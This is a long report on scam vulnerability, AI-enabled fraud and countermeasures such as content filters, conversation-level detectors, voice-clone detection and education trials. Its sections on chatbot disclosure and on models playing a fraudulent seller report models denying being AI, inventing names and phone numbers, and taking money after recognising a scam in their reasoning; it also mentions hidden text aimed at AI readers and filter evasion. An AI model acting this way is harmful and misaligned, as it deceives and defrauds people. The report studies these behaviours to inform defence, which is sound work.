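Evidence that loneliness makes people vulnerable comes mostly from questionnaires. Lichtenberg, Tocco and Moray (2021), in *Perceived Financial Vulnerability Is Related to Perceived Cognitive Impairment and Living Alone*, surveyed 258 older adults through a website. People who lived alone scored higher on financial vulnerability, but the correlation was only 0.21, so living alone accounts for about 4% of the variation in scores. Believing that one's memory had worsened correlated more strongly, at 0.35. Weissberger (2024), in *Age Modifies the Interactive Effect of Loneliness and Social Support*, surveyed 342 Israelis aged 60 and over. Loneliness was associated with vulnerability, but less strongly among people who felt well supported by others.

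A survey at a single moment can't show whether loneliness came before vulnerability. Han, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Interpersonal Dysfunction Predicts Subsequent Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, found that loneliness came first, but they followed only 26 people, for six months. Earlier surveys had also linked feeling old to financial vulnerability. Bergman and Weissberger (2025), in *Subjective Age and Financial Exploitation Vulnerability in Older Adults*, questioned 82 people twice, six months apart, and found that vulnerability predicted feeling older later on, but not the reverse, which is evidence against the idea that feeling old makes people easier to exploit.

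In the mock scam, which recorded what people did, loneliness made no detectable difference. This conflicts with the questionnaires less than it seems to, because a call about a benefits account lasts a few minutes and offers no company, whereas a romance-baiting scam offers weeks of attention. Loneliness probably matters more in romance-baiting, but ethics rules prevent researchers from staging such a scam with real losses. Studies of real victims can also mislead, because scam workers select lonely targets.

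These studies of loneliness, living alone and lack of support do not measure the risk of fraud among people who have just lost a husband or wife. A higher risk is plausible, because a newly bereaved person may be grieving while taking charge of unfamiliar bank accounts.

### People defrauded before

In the Gallup survey, 24% of adults said they had fallen for a scam as an adult, and 10% had done so more than once. If everyone faced the same risk, and being scammed once didn't change the risk of being scammed again, only about 3% would have fallen for more than one. Age explains some of the difference, since an 80-year-old has had more years to encounter scammers than a 20-year-old.

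Hu, Andrade and Chen (2025), in *Who's at Risk and Why?*, analysed a survey of 8,151 Chinese adults aged 57 and over. Those with earlier experience of fraud were more exposed to scams, and this experience was also linked to victimisation and how much they lost.

A first loss may raise the risk of a second, for example by making the victim a target for recovery scams. Or whatever exposed them the first time may still be present. The surveys don't distinguish between these explanations. In the mock scam, 7 of the 19 earlier victims the caller reached went along, a lower share than in the group as a whole. The sample is too small to show that experience protects people, but it doesn't suggest that past victims are easier to deceive.

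### Groups that researchers often miss

Most studies of financial fraud concern older adults, as *Financial Fraud Victimization Among Young Adults in Taiwan* points out. The American surveys discussed here include younger adults, but no one under 18.

In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 78% of adults under 30 said they knew at least a fair amount about avoiding scams, compared with 64% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group had also lost money more often. Some of their confidence may be misplaced, or they may be better at spotting scams but encounter more of them. They also encounter different scams, and according to the FTC, younger Americans are much more likely than older ones to report losing money to job scams.

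Evidence on mental illness is inconsistent. Button and colleagues cite several studies that link depression to being defrauded, and Leguizamon and colleagues cite one in which symptoms of depression predicted being defrauded over the next four years. The mock scam showed no such link, but it was a poor test because few of its participants had many symptoms.

The lack of fraud figures for people with intellectual disabilities does not mean that their risk is low. Yu and colleagues note that most surveys and interview studies of fraud do not recruit people with cognitive impairment, and these studies may leave out people with intellectual disabilities for the same reasons.

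Migrants are also hard to identify in the data. Gottfried and colleagues report that 29% of Black adults, 25% of Hispanic adults and 22% of Asian adults had lost money to an online scam or attack, compared with 18% of white adults. But ethnicity is a poor proxy for migration status or language, and the figure for Asian adults covers only English speakers. It would exclude someone who reads mainly Cantonese and rarely received a convincing scam message before machine translation improved. Poverty may explain part of the difference between ethnic groups, since 26% of people in lower-income households had lost money, compared with 15% in upper-income ones.

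### Traits and circumstances

A trait such as poor financial literacy makes someone more vulnerable for years, while an urgent message on a bad day can fool almost anyone. The evidence that circumstances matter is stronger in one way, because researchers can change a message but can't randomly assign people a personality. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, for example, similar undergraduates clicked far more often when an email threatened their course registration than when it was less relevant to their lives.

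Scammers tailor their offers to the news. Button and colleagues describe fake offers of protective equipment during the pandemic, and false refunds when energy prices rose after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A refund offer is more believable to someone who has just opened an alarming bill.

The same trait can protect a person from one scam and expose them to another. People who worry about the safety of their savings may ignore a stranger's investment tip, but scammers exploit that same worry with the fake security alerts that the FTC describes. Some victims have emptied their retirement accounts because they believed this would keep the money safe.

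People are more vulnerable when they are isolated during a scam, as well as when they are isolated in general. For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 and over about calls from scammers impersonating relatives. Participants often relied on people they trusted to help them detect scams. A caller who forbids the victim to speak to anyone else, as Deborah Del Mastro's did, removes that help even if the victim has a large and attentive family.

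Older people can also avoid a scam by thinking it through, if they have a moment to do so. In *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, a study from Hong Kong, one participant received a call about a lucky-draw prize, and the caller demanded an identity card number. The participant objected that the organisers would already have the name of anyone who had entered, so the demand made no sense.

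### Where AI could make a difference

Few researchers have tested which people are more susceptible to scams made with AI. Bhatti and colleagues observe that research on scam susceptibility and research on fake voices have largely developed separately. Heiding and Lermen tested their phishing emails only on older volunteers.

The Ontario Securities Commission, a Canadian financial regulator, tested the effect of AI on investment scams in *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024). More than 2,000 Canadians divided an imaginary $10,000 among six investments in a simulated social media feed. They put 22% more into scams with AI-enhanced materials than into conventional scams. People may be more careful with real savings, and the average doesn't show which participants the AI materials affected most.

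The table separates what researchers have measured from what people often infer.

| What AI adds | Who might be most affected | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patience over weeks of chat | Lonely or isolated people | After a week of texting, volunteers trusted an AI agent more than a human partner | Lonely people trust the AI more than others do and lose more money |
| Fluency in many languages | Migrants and speakers of languages that scammers used to neglect | Scam workers use ChatGPT to write in several languages | These people now lose more than they did before |
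| Replies that fit a person's mood | Bereaved, frightened or depressed people | Models trained to be warm made more errors when a user expressed sadness | Scammers take more money from distressed people by using AI |

To test these inferences, researchers would have to give the same AI conversations to people who differ in loneliness, language or mood and compare the results. Until then, it is reasonable to expect AI to harm these groups more, but the size of the difference is unknown.

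AI could also lead to more victims with none of the usual risk factors. Herley's model predicts that scammers will pursue less promising targets when conversations take less effort. If that happens, questionnaires that identified earlier victims will miss more of the new ones.

### Harm after the loss

Surveys suggest that scams cause emotional harm more often than serious financial harm, although each survey defines victims differently. In the Gallup survey, the median loss was $500, but 73% of adults whose household had experienced a scam said it had harmed their mental health or wellbeing. In GASA's *State of Scams in The United States of America* (2026), a survey of 3,110 adults by an international anti-scam group, 59% of victims reported such harm. Of the people in the Pew survey who had lost money, 30% said it hurt their finances a great deal or a fair amount.

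For some people the harm is severe. Button and colleagues describe a study of 215 South Korean regions from 2015 to 2019, in which increases in fraud were followed by higher suicide rates the next year. Regional figures can't show that the people who died were fraud victims, and a local economic slump could have raised both fraud and suicide rates. Still, the findings fit other research that Button and colleagues cite on depression and suicide among older victims.

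Shame makes this harm harder to see. Yu and colleagues explain that older victims may hide what happened for fear that others will doubt their mental abilities and restrict their independence. Research cited in the Taiwanese paper describes self-blame and embarrassment after fraud in general, so younger victims have reasons to stay silent too.

In the Pew survey, only 26% of the people who had lost money told the police. The share was 16% among those whose finances had suffered little or not at all, and 42% among those whose finances had suffered a fair amount or more. Many in the first group may have thought reporting wasn't worth the trouble. In the second group, shame is one likely reason for not reporting, though some people don't know where to report a scam. The increase from 16% to 42% suggests that the FTC's upper estimate of total losses is too high, since that estimate assumes people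 report very large losses no more often than moderate ones.

Hiding a fraud from family can also lead to further losses. If older people depend on relatives to help them recognise scams, a victim who has not told them about the first one has nobody to consult when a "lawyer" calls and offers to recover the money.

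## How well automated detectors recognise scams

Phone software that scans messages for signs of fraud may warn a victim who has nobody to consult. But while the scammer is building trust, most of the messages are small talk that an honest person could have written.

### Content filters

Gressel and colleagues tested three content filters that developers can add to chatbots: OpenAI's Moderation API, Google's Perspective and Meta's Llama Guard 3. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from sending real romance-baiting conversations to outside companies, so they had a language model write 250 simulated ones using tactics from a scammers' playbook. Each dialogue covered seven days of contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 messages a day, and stopped before the scammer tried to extract money. Three experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers also generated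 250 dialogues each for tax scams, overpayment scams and ordinary chat.

The filters judged every message separately. The table shows the share of dialogues in which at least one message set off the filter.

| Type of dialogue | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Overpayment scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
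| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the romance-baiting dialogues, but the researchers read the flagged messages and found that every flag was a mistake. The filter had flagged one message as harassment because it affectionately teased the other person about being awkward. None of the three filters therefore recognised any of the romance-baiting scams. The length of the dialogues probably explains many of the mistaken flags. A week of chat contained 210 to 350 messages, so a filter that wrongly flagged only one message in 1,300 would still flag about a fifth of the dialogues.

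Llama Guard's score on tax scams shows that a filter can catch fraud when the threats and demands are in the text. The other two filters scored zero, which is less surprising because their makers designed them to catch abuse and toxic language. All the dialogues were synthetic, and a model following a playbook may write more smoothly than a tired human scammer working to a quota.

Other safety classifiers do better on scam dialogues in general. *AI-in-the-Loop* (2025) compared several, including three generations of Llama Guard, and MD-Judge performed best. On one dataset it missed 4.5% of scams, though its published scores imply that about 15% of the conversations it flagged were harmless.

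### Whether a chatbot admits to being one

A suspicious target can also ask whether they are talking to a machine. Gressel and colleagues told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked each model this question in five different wordings, 20 times per wording. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the speaker was an AI.

Newer models vary widely in how often they disclose that they are AIs when asked. For *RealityTest* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute collected 3,152 messages that people in 49 countries would send to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They then put the direct questions among these to 17 text models playing roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instruction about disclosure. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI in 13% of its answers, GPT-5.1 in 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 92%.

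A scammer can prevent most of these disclosures with a one-sentence instruction. When the researchers told the six best performers (three text models and three speech models) never to reveal that they were AI, disclosure rates fell to between 3% and 27%. A denial is therefore almost no evidence that the other party is human.

Only 31% of the collected messages asked directly, so many people would never receive a denial. People were less direct in dating scenarios, perhaps because the question could offend a genuine match.

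A professional role can make models less likely to disclose that they are AI, even when they are not told to hide it. When *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) asked models about the source of their expertise, they disclosed that they were AI in more than 99% of answers without a professional role, but in 36.2% with one. In the role of financial adviser, which fake investment mentors also play, the figure was 60.1%.

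*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) proposes training models to answer truthfully whenever someone directly asks whether they are human, while leaving them free to play a role otherwise. A companion chatbot could still be someone's "girlfriend", but it could not claim to be a person. The rule would make commercial models less useful for romance scams. It would do little about a human worker who takes over to answer that question, or about an open-weight model that a scammer has retrained.

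### Models that notice the fraud and continue

A model writing a scammer's messages can also detect the scam. In Squire's furniture experiment, which used models from autumn 2026, Grok 4.7 refused to play the fraudulent seller in all of its 120 conversations. Meta's Muse Spark stopped selling and warned the buyer in 55 of its 120. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused, but in 88 conversations it agreed that the buyer did not have to pay until the furniture arrived, which protected the buyer just as well.

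Several other models ran the scam as instructed. When a wary buyer wanted proof of identity, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 sometimes invented a name or phone number. Kimi invented a phone number for 16 of these buyers, all of whom paid.

Across the experiment, models acting as sellers recognised the scam in 472 conversations, usually in their private reasoning, but still took the money in 133 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accounted for 65 of the 133. In one, it reasoned that the sale seemed legitimate because it intended to deliver the furniture, although it had none to deliver. A company could use such reasoning as a warning sign, at least when the request for money comes within a few messages, as it did in this experiment.

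### From single messages to whole conversations

Many scam detectors judge one message at a time. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) improved a detector of this kind. The detector picks out links, telephone numbers and company names in a text message, checks whether they belong together, and then classifies the message. Among 1,210 text messages, it caught all 287 phishing attempts and misclassified 1.5% of the legitimate ones.

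The same detector found only about 7% of the scams in LoveFraud02, a collection of 83 real conversations with romance fraudsters. It detected those scams only after more than 300 messages on average, presumably because it could not flag a conversation until a suspicious link or request appeared.

The researchers therefore added a second detector that follows the whole conversation. After the first three messages, a language model summarises the exchange, including who the stranger claims to be, and estimates the threat. It updates the summary every five messages if nothing seems wrong and every two if the threat is high. It looks for developments such as quick intimacy, a changing life story, a move to another app, a request for secrecy or talk of money.

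With this addition, the system flagged all 83 conversations, half of them by the sixth message, although their median length was 469 messages. A version that saw only the last six messages flagged 48%, so remembering the earlier conversation helped.

But LoveFraud02 contains no harmless conversations, so a program that flagged every stranger after six messages would also have scored 100%. The researchers' second collection, ConScamBench-278, is a better test because it has 150 harmless conversations as well as 128 scams. The system caught 126 of the scams and raised four false alarms, a false positive rate of 2.7%.

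Even that rate depends on the kind of harmless conversation tested. Most of the 150 came from collections of everyday dialogue, and the researchers wrote only 15 to resemble scams. They attribute all four false alarms to these 15, which would mean a false positive rate of about 27% for harmless conversations that look suspicious. They also wrote a separate set of 76 such conversations, and the system wrongly flagged five (6.6%), including two of the ten that began with a genuine wrong number.

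The choice of language model also matters. *Beyond Detection* (2026) had five models monitor 240 scam conversations and 60 legitimate ones as they unfolded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 231 of the scams and raised one false alarm, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B never intervened. GPT-4o raised 12 false alarms and Llama 3.1 8B raised 19. Claude's one false alarm in 60 is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 9%.

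It is harder to predict when a scammer will ask for money. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PreScam*, reconstructed 11,573 scam conversations from reports sent to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. They tested whether software could predict if the next message would ask for money. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a small model trained on these cases scored 83. A baseline that only counted the rounds of conversation so far scored 78, and four general language models without special training scored between 63 and 70.

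Those four were not the strongest models available, and victims' summaries leave out most of the small talk. But the result suggests that general knowledge of scams isn't enough to judge how close a scam is to the demand. When the researchers set each method to a 10% false positive rate, its first alert came on average only one or two rounds before the demand.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Scams make up almost half of ConScamBench-278, so 97% of the system's alerts there were correct. In ordinary use, scams are far rarer. The share of alerts that are correct is

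(*s* × *d*) / (*s* × *d* + (1 − *s*) × *f*)

where *s* is the share of calls or conversations that are scams, *d* is the share of scams the detector catches, and *f* is its false positive rate.

Suppose 1 call in 2,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 95% of scams with a false positive rate of 1%. Of 200,000 calls, 100 would be scams, and the detector would catch 95 of them. It would also flag 1% of the 199,900 harmless calls, producing 1,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 2,094 alerts would be correct, or about 1 in 22. Someone who takes five calls a day would get about 18 false alarms and roughly one correct warning a year, and might well start ignoring the alerts before the correct one came.

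The system that Adnan and colleagues built would do worse. If its error rates stayed the same and 1 in every 2,000 conversations were a scam, about 1 in 55 of its alerts would be correct.

A detector can avoid many false alarms by staying silent on most calls. The table compares some ways of doing this for the same 200,000 calls. In this example, 80% of harmless calls and no scam calls come from people in the user's contacts, and payment comes up in 90% of scam calls and 5% of harmless ones. These percentages are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

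| When the detector can raise an alert | Scams caught | False alarms | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| On any call | 95 | 1,999 | 4.5% |
| Only when the caller is not a contact | 95 | 400 | 19% |
| Only when the call mentions payment | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| The same, with a 3% false positive rate | 86 | 300 | 22% |

If the detector waits for a mention of payment, nearly half its alerts are correct, but it misses nine or ten more scams. The last row is more realistic, because harmless calls about payment, such as a bank checking a suspicious transaction, resemble scams more than a chat with a dentist's receptionist does. Waiting also delays the warning, and the detector would miss a caller who wants a password and never mentions money. In a romance-baiting scam, it would give no warning during the weeks of trust-building, though it could still give one before the first transfer.

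### Warnings on the phone

Google has built scam warnings into some Android phones. A small language model on the phone analyses conversations as they happen. If a caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery, for example, the phone makes a sound, vibrates and displays a warning, according to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. The feature is on by default for text messages but off by default for calls.

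In February 2026, Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced that a more capable model on the newest phones could better detect romance-baiting in text messages. This should help with "wrong number" texts, but the feature only covers messages sent through Google's own app, and romance-baiting scammers usually try to move the conversation to WhatsApp or Telegram early on. It also ignores messages from anyone in the user's contacts, and a victim who has chatted with someone for weeks may well have saved the number.

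Google's announcements give neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate for these warnings. Google says Android blocks or warns about more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month, but this figure doesn't show how many of those suspicions were correct. Google's help page *Use Scam Detection* says the feature can't detect every scam call and is not fully accurate.

Another Google feature warns people who open certain financial apps during a suspicious call and makes them wait 30 seconds before continuing. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* says a British trial helped thousands of users end calls that could have cost them a lot of money, but a company can't easily know which calls would have led to losses.

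The South Korean telephone company KT launched a call detector in January 2025 and reported 90.3% accuracy after two months. According to Asia Business Daily, this came from 1,528 calls that the detector had marked "caution" or "danger", so it seems to be the share of alerts that were correct. It doesn't measure how many scams the detector missed. KT confirmed 392 of the calls as scams, either through a police blacklist or because the caller had impersonated police or prosecutors. Commsrisk, a trade site, praised the company for admitting to false alarms at all. KT's figure for the first half of 2025 was 91.6% across 14.6 million analysed calls, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection*.

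If 1 call in 2,000 were a scam and KT caught 95% of scams, it could flag only about one harmless call in 20,000 for 90% of its alerts to be correct. A detector that warns only in blatant cases could achieve this, but KT's figure covers only the alerts it could verify. To confirm such a low false positive rate, researchers would need to test the detector on about 60,000 harmless calls without a false alarm.

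The South Korean mobile carrier LG Uplus reports 95% accuracy for a scam-call detector that runs on the phone, according to *Real time On device Vishing Detection and Anti DeepVoice Protection* (2025), a case study from the mobile industry association GSMA. It is unclear what the 95% measures. If it is the share of all calls classified correctly, a program that never gave a warning would score higher, at 99.95%, when 1 call in 2,000 is a scam.

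Academic tests of call detectors are easier to interpret but further from real use. *Before the Warning Comes Too Late* (2026) tested a system that updates its estimate of whether a call is a scam during the call. It could often identify a scam before the call ended, but a simpler model did slightly better at every stage. The English calls were scripted and used synthetic speech, without the interruptions and background noise of real ones. The software kept up with live speech on a server, but the researchers did not try it on a phone. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (2026) tested open models on several voice-phishing tasks and found that even large ones were poor at identifying a call's topic and following its structure.

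### Detecting cloned voices

Fake-audio detectors analyse the sound of a call rather than what the caller says. Speech software leaves slight traces that a person may not hear, and a detector is trained to use them to distinguish generated speech from real recordings. It has to work on voices from cloning software that was not in its training data, and on sound that has passed through a telephone network.

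Telephone audio is hard for detectors to assess because networks and calling apps compress speech to save data. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) explains that many detectors rely on traces at frequencies above 8 kHz, which this compression discards. Researchers usually train and test them on clean recordings, mostly in English, so published scores may be a poor guide to how well detectors work on a noisy call in Portuguese.

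Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, compressed real and fake speech by different amounts and found that detectors made more errors as the data rate fell. With two of the AI-based compression methods they tested, the detectors' main error at low rates was mistaking real speech for fake. A parent on a poor connection might therefore be warned that a real call from their child is fake.

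Some cloning software now generates speech using AI-based compression. A detector can learn to treat traces of that compression as a sign of fakery, but this fails when a real voice has been compressed the same way. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that compression sharply reduced the accuracy of otherwise robust detectors, and that detectors trained to look for its traces were the most fragile.

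New methods are narrowing the gap. In *What Survives the Codec Shift*, Xu (2026) combined two kinds of acoustic evidence and cut the equal error rate by 54% compared with the best existing system. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate when its threshold is set so that it misses fakes and flags real voices equally often. The reduction was 61% for voices from unfamiliar software of the newer kind. Detectors are improving fast enough that today's failures may not last, although cloning software is improving too.

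Companies already use artificial-voice detectors on live calls. LG Uplus's detector flagged more than 5,500 calls in its first month, according to GSMA's *device vishing and anti-deepvoice protection*, but the figure doesn't show how many of the voices were fake. Even a perfect detector would miss scammers who use their own voices and flag legitimate businesses that use artificial ones. By contrast, the latest version of KT's detector, launched in November 2026, analyses the caller's words as well as their voice and manner of speaking, according to Edaily's *말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다* (2026).

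### What AI companies can see across accounts

A company that runs a language model can look beyond a single conversation, as Anthropic did with the network of fake dating apps. Its investigators can check for translated work quotas, lists of targets or several accounts using the same script. They can also examine an account before closing it, so a false alarm from an automated detector takes some staff time but need not affect an innocent customer.

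Heiding and Lermen note that OpenAI has reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks of various kinds, and that Anthropic does similar work. They object that this monitoring is voluntary and inconsistent between companies, and suggest making it a legal requirement. Published cases can't show how effective the monitoring is, because nobody knows how many networks the companies missed. Monitoring also misses scammers who run open-weight models, and many who use AI through another company's product.

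Companies could also monitor the model itself. *GAVEL* (2026) looks for patterns in a model's internal activity and applies rules about which combinations indicate misuse, including romance-baiting. To test for false alarms, the researchers built 500 harmless but closely related conversations for each type of misuse, a harder test than everyday small talk.

### Evasion and privacy

Scammers can adapt to any detector that judges wording. Heiding and Lermen point out that criminals have access to the same models as defenders and can revise a message until it passes. Language models can also write a different email for every target, which defeats filters that look for known text. Some emails contain hidden text aimed at the AI system reading them. But at some point the victim has to send money, and detectors that focus on the request for it are harder to evade by rewording. The scammer can still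 move that request to a channel the detector doesn't cover.

A detector that monitored people wherever they communicate would have to read a great deal of private conversation, nearly all of it innocent. Romance-baiting chats are especially sensitive because victims confide in the scammer about illness, family and money. The other person may also be an honest stranger who never agreed to have the conversation analysed. Google's scam detection feature for calls beeps at the start of the call and during it to let both people know it is on.

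Running the detector on the phone avoids sending the conversation to a company. Google does not store call audio or transcripts, and it receives recent messages only if the user reports the sender. Adnan and colleagues chose open-weight models that an organisation can run on its own machines, though their system still sends company names to an outside search service. *One Size Fits All?* (2025) proposes removing personal details from a call transcript before a language model analyses it, and lets the amount removed be adjusted. Removing more gives the user more privacy, but it may also remove the bank name or account number that would have revealed the scam.

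Developers also need realistic conversations to improve their detectors. For *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026), a security company supplied 1,115 synthetic customer-service conversations because privacy restrictions ruled out sharing real ones. Telephone companies can ask their own customers for permission to use real calls. *LG유플러스 익시오, 통화음성원본 제한적 수집* (박, 2026) reported that LG Uplus, which had trained its call app's AI only on transcripts, began asking users in August 2026 for consent to collect the original audio too, partly to improve scam detection. KT needed approval from South Korea's privacy regulator before launching a version of its detector that recognises individual speakers, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Announces 1 Trillion Won Investment*.

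### Checking the sender instead

Because an honest message and a fraudulent one can be identical, Heiding and Lermen favour verifying the sender, which doesn't require anyone to judge what the message means. A bank could digitally sign each message with a secret key, and the recipient's software would check the signature against the bank's public key. A scammer without the secret key could not produce a valid signature, however well a language model imitated the bank's style.

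A simple check of a message's links and contact details can reduce false alarms. The system by Adnan and colleagues compares them with those of the company that supposedly sent the message. Without this step, the system caught just as many scams in ConScamBench-278, but its false positive rate rose from 2.7% to 6.7%.

Signatures only help if most genuine senders use them. Many real banks and clinics still send unsigned messages, so a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud. Criminals can also send messages from a real account they have taken over, or register a web domain with a name close to a real bank's. Heiding and Lermen suggest requiring identity checks for anyone who buys a domain, which would make it harder to register these lookalike domains.

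Gausen and colleagues describe tools that mark content as AI-generated, using watermarks hidden in text or sound, or signed records of where a file came from. An audio watermark only helps if it survives compression on the way to the listener and the listener's phone checks for it. A scammer can also choose software that adds no watermark, so finding none doesn't show that a voice is human.

Verifying a sender's identity is most useful against scammers who impersonate a bank, the police or a relative. In romance-baiting scams, the scammer usually poses as a private individual the victim has never heard of, so there is no genuine sender to compare them with. Required identity checks would make these personas more expensive to create, but scam compounds already buy other people's identity documents to open accounts. Identity checks also would not stop someone from lying about an investment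 under their real name.

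## Warnings, payment controls and laws

A fraudster who uses a real name passes identity checks, so the target still has to recognise the lie. Governments and banks try to teach people to do this, and researchers have run randomised trials to test whether the lessons work.

### Teaching people to spot scams

Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) divided 2,000 American adults into three groups. One watched a three-minute video about investment fraud, one read the same information, and one got no lesson. The lesson covered five common techniques, such as promising huge returns or rushing the buyer. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how willing they would be to invest in genuine and fraudulent offers.

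People who had just read the text gave the fraudulent offers an average rating of 3.0, compared with 5.4 for people who had no lesson. The video worked almost as well. Willingness to make genuine investments fell much less, by 12% after the text and 7% after the video, so the lessons mostly improved people's judgement and made them only slightly more suspicious of offers in general.

Six months later, a single lesson no longer had any effect. Participants who received a second lesson after three months were still 10% less willing to invest in the frauds than the untaught group. But people with low scores for cognitive ability or financial literacy did not benefit even from two lessons. This is a serious weakness, because the people who went along with the caller in the Chicago mock scam had lower financial literacy than the sceptics.

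More active lessons have had mixed results. *ShieldUp!* (2025) tested a mobile game in India that teaches players how scammers manipulate people. Players were still better at recognising scams 21 days later. At first they were also more suspicious of genuine offers such as cashback rewards, but this had worn off by the follow-up. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), Deng, Chen and colleagues had 144 older adults in China practise with a language model. Those who chatted with a simulated scammer, or tried to talk a simulated victim out of paying, became better at identifying signs of fraud than people who only read about them. At the follow-up, the groups no longer differed.

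Ordinary lists of tips may only make people warier. In a Kenyan study, *Can you spot a scam?* (Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues, 2023), people given such tips identified more scams but also mistook more genuine messages for scams. Their ability to tell the two apart did not improve significantly. They seemed especially likely to misjudge genuine messages that resembled scams, which gives banks a reason to stop sending customers urgent messages with links.

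Unlike these trials, which all measured answers to test questions, *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024) measured what victims did. The US Postal Inspection Service wrote to older people to tell them they had sent money to mail scammers and to explain how to recognise such scams. For the next four months, the researchers checked whether inspectors had intercepted new letters to scammers from the same people's addresses. One letter reduced repeat victimisation by 8.6% compared with no letter, and six mailings reduced it by 22.4%.

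This trial is the best evidence that education prevents real losses, and posting a few letters is cheap. But the letters told recipients that they personally had paid a scammer, which a general awareness campaign can't do. The trial also could not detect people who stopped answering scam letters but lost money to telephone scams instead.

A warning can also come during the scam. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) tested this in a simulated phone scam and found that a single warning did not significantly raise people's suspicion (p = 0.34), though with only 60 people in the two groups, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. Warnings from a language model did make people more suspicious once the caller began to apply pressure and ask for payment.

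### Code words and calling back

The FBI and Taiwan's Criminal Investigation Bureau advise families to agree on a secret word that a relative can give in an emergency call, according to *Fixed family code words and shared rotating codes* (2026). The marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed recommends the same. No trial seems to have tested whether families with a code word lose less money.

The closest research on code words is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), in which 14 people in seven pairs of relatives or friends took part in a simulated scam. It combined a clone of a familiar person's voice with that person's usual number on the screen, and was highly persuasive. The only immediate defence participants could think of was a code word, which the researchers did not test.

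Many of the older adults whom LaRubbio and colleagues interviewed had already agreed on code words with their families. Others preferred to ask a question that only a relative could answer. One woman got rid of a caller by asking which of her three grandsons he was. Both methods work only if the target becomes suspicious enough to ask, and a good voice clone makes that less likely. People can also forget the code word under stress, and a fake kidnapper can refuse to let the "victim" answer.

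A blogger has proposed replacing a family's fixed code word with six-digit codes like those used to sign in to websites. Every family member's phone would compute the same code, which would change every 30 seconds, and each side of the call would read out half. A stranger would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing three digits, and an overheard old code would not help them. But everyone in the family would have to install an app, and a frightened grandparent would have to open it during the call.

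A simpler precaution is to verify an unexpected request through a number or app the person already trusts, as Huffman (2026) advises in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*. Scammers can make a familiar number appear on an incoming call, but this does not let them answer a call to that number. Nobody seems to have measured how much money this advice saves either, and some of the people LaRubbio and colleagues interviewed worried that their relatives might not pick up. A scammer may also try to prevent the call by keeping the victim on the line, as one did for hours with Deborah Del Mastro, so a second person in the house may have to make it.

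### Reaching victims during a scam

In early 2024 the FBI began calling and emailing people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, many of which were still going on. By April 2026 this programme, Operation Level Up, had notified almost 9,000 people and saved them an estimated $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. In 2025, agents also referred 38 people to a specialist for suicide intervention, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report*.

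The estimated savings come to about $62,000 per person. Any such estimate depends on how much more each victim is assumed to have been likely to lose. Some would have run out of money or discovered the fraud within days, and others might have borrowed against their homes. The 22% of people notified in 2025 who already knew about the scam had less to gain from the call. If all of that year's estimated $225 million in savings came from the others, their average saving would be about $76,000.

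The FBI can't call every victim on the same day. If it called them in random order, it could compare what people paid while waiting with what others paid after their call. That would give a firmer estimate of the calls' effect without deliberately leaving some victims unwarned, which would be unethical.

Most of the people the FBI contacts don't know they are being defrauded, so an agent has to convince them that a friend or partner of several months does not exist. To believe the agent, victims must also accept that their money is gone, though they may have seen profits on a screen and even withdrawn some of them.

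The call resembles a scam because criminals often impersonate the police. One group that OpenAI investigated had imitated the FBI's own complaint site. A person who doubts the agent can hang up and call the local FBI office on its published number. There is no reliable figure for how many people reject the warning, but Singapore's government considered the problem serious enough to legislate. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict a person's account for 30 days at a time if they reasonably believe the person is about to pay a scammer. The order can protect someone who refuses every warning, but it overrides an adult's decision about their own money.

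### Decoys that waste scammers' time

Companies also use chatbots to keep scammers talking. In 2024 the British mobile network O2 introduced Daisy, a chatbot that poses as a grandmother, answers scam calls and rambles about family and knitting. O2 reported that it had kept some callers on the line for up to 40 minutes. Apate.ai, which grew out of research at Macquarie University in Sydney, runs similar bots and passes on what scammers reveal, such as the bank accounts they want victims to pay into.

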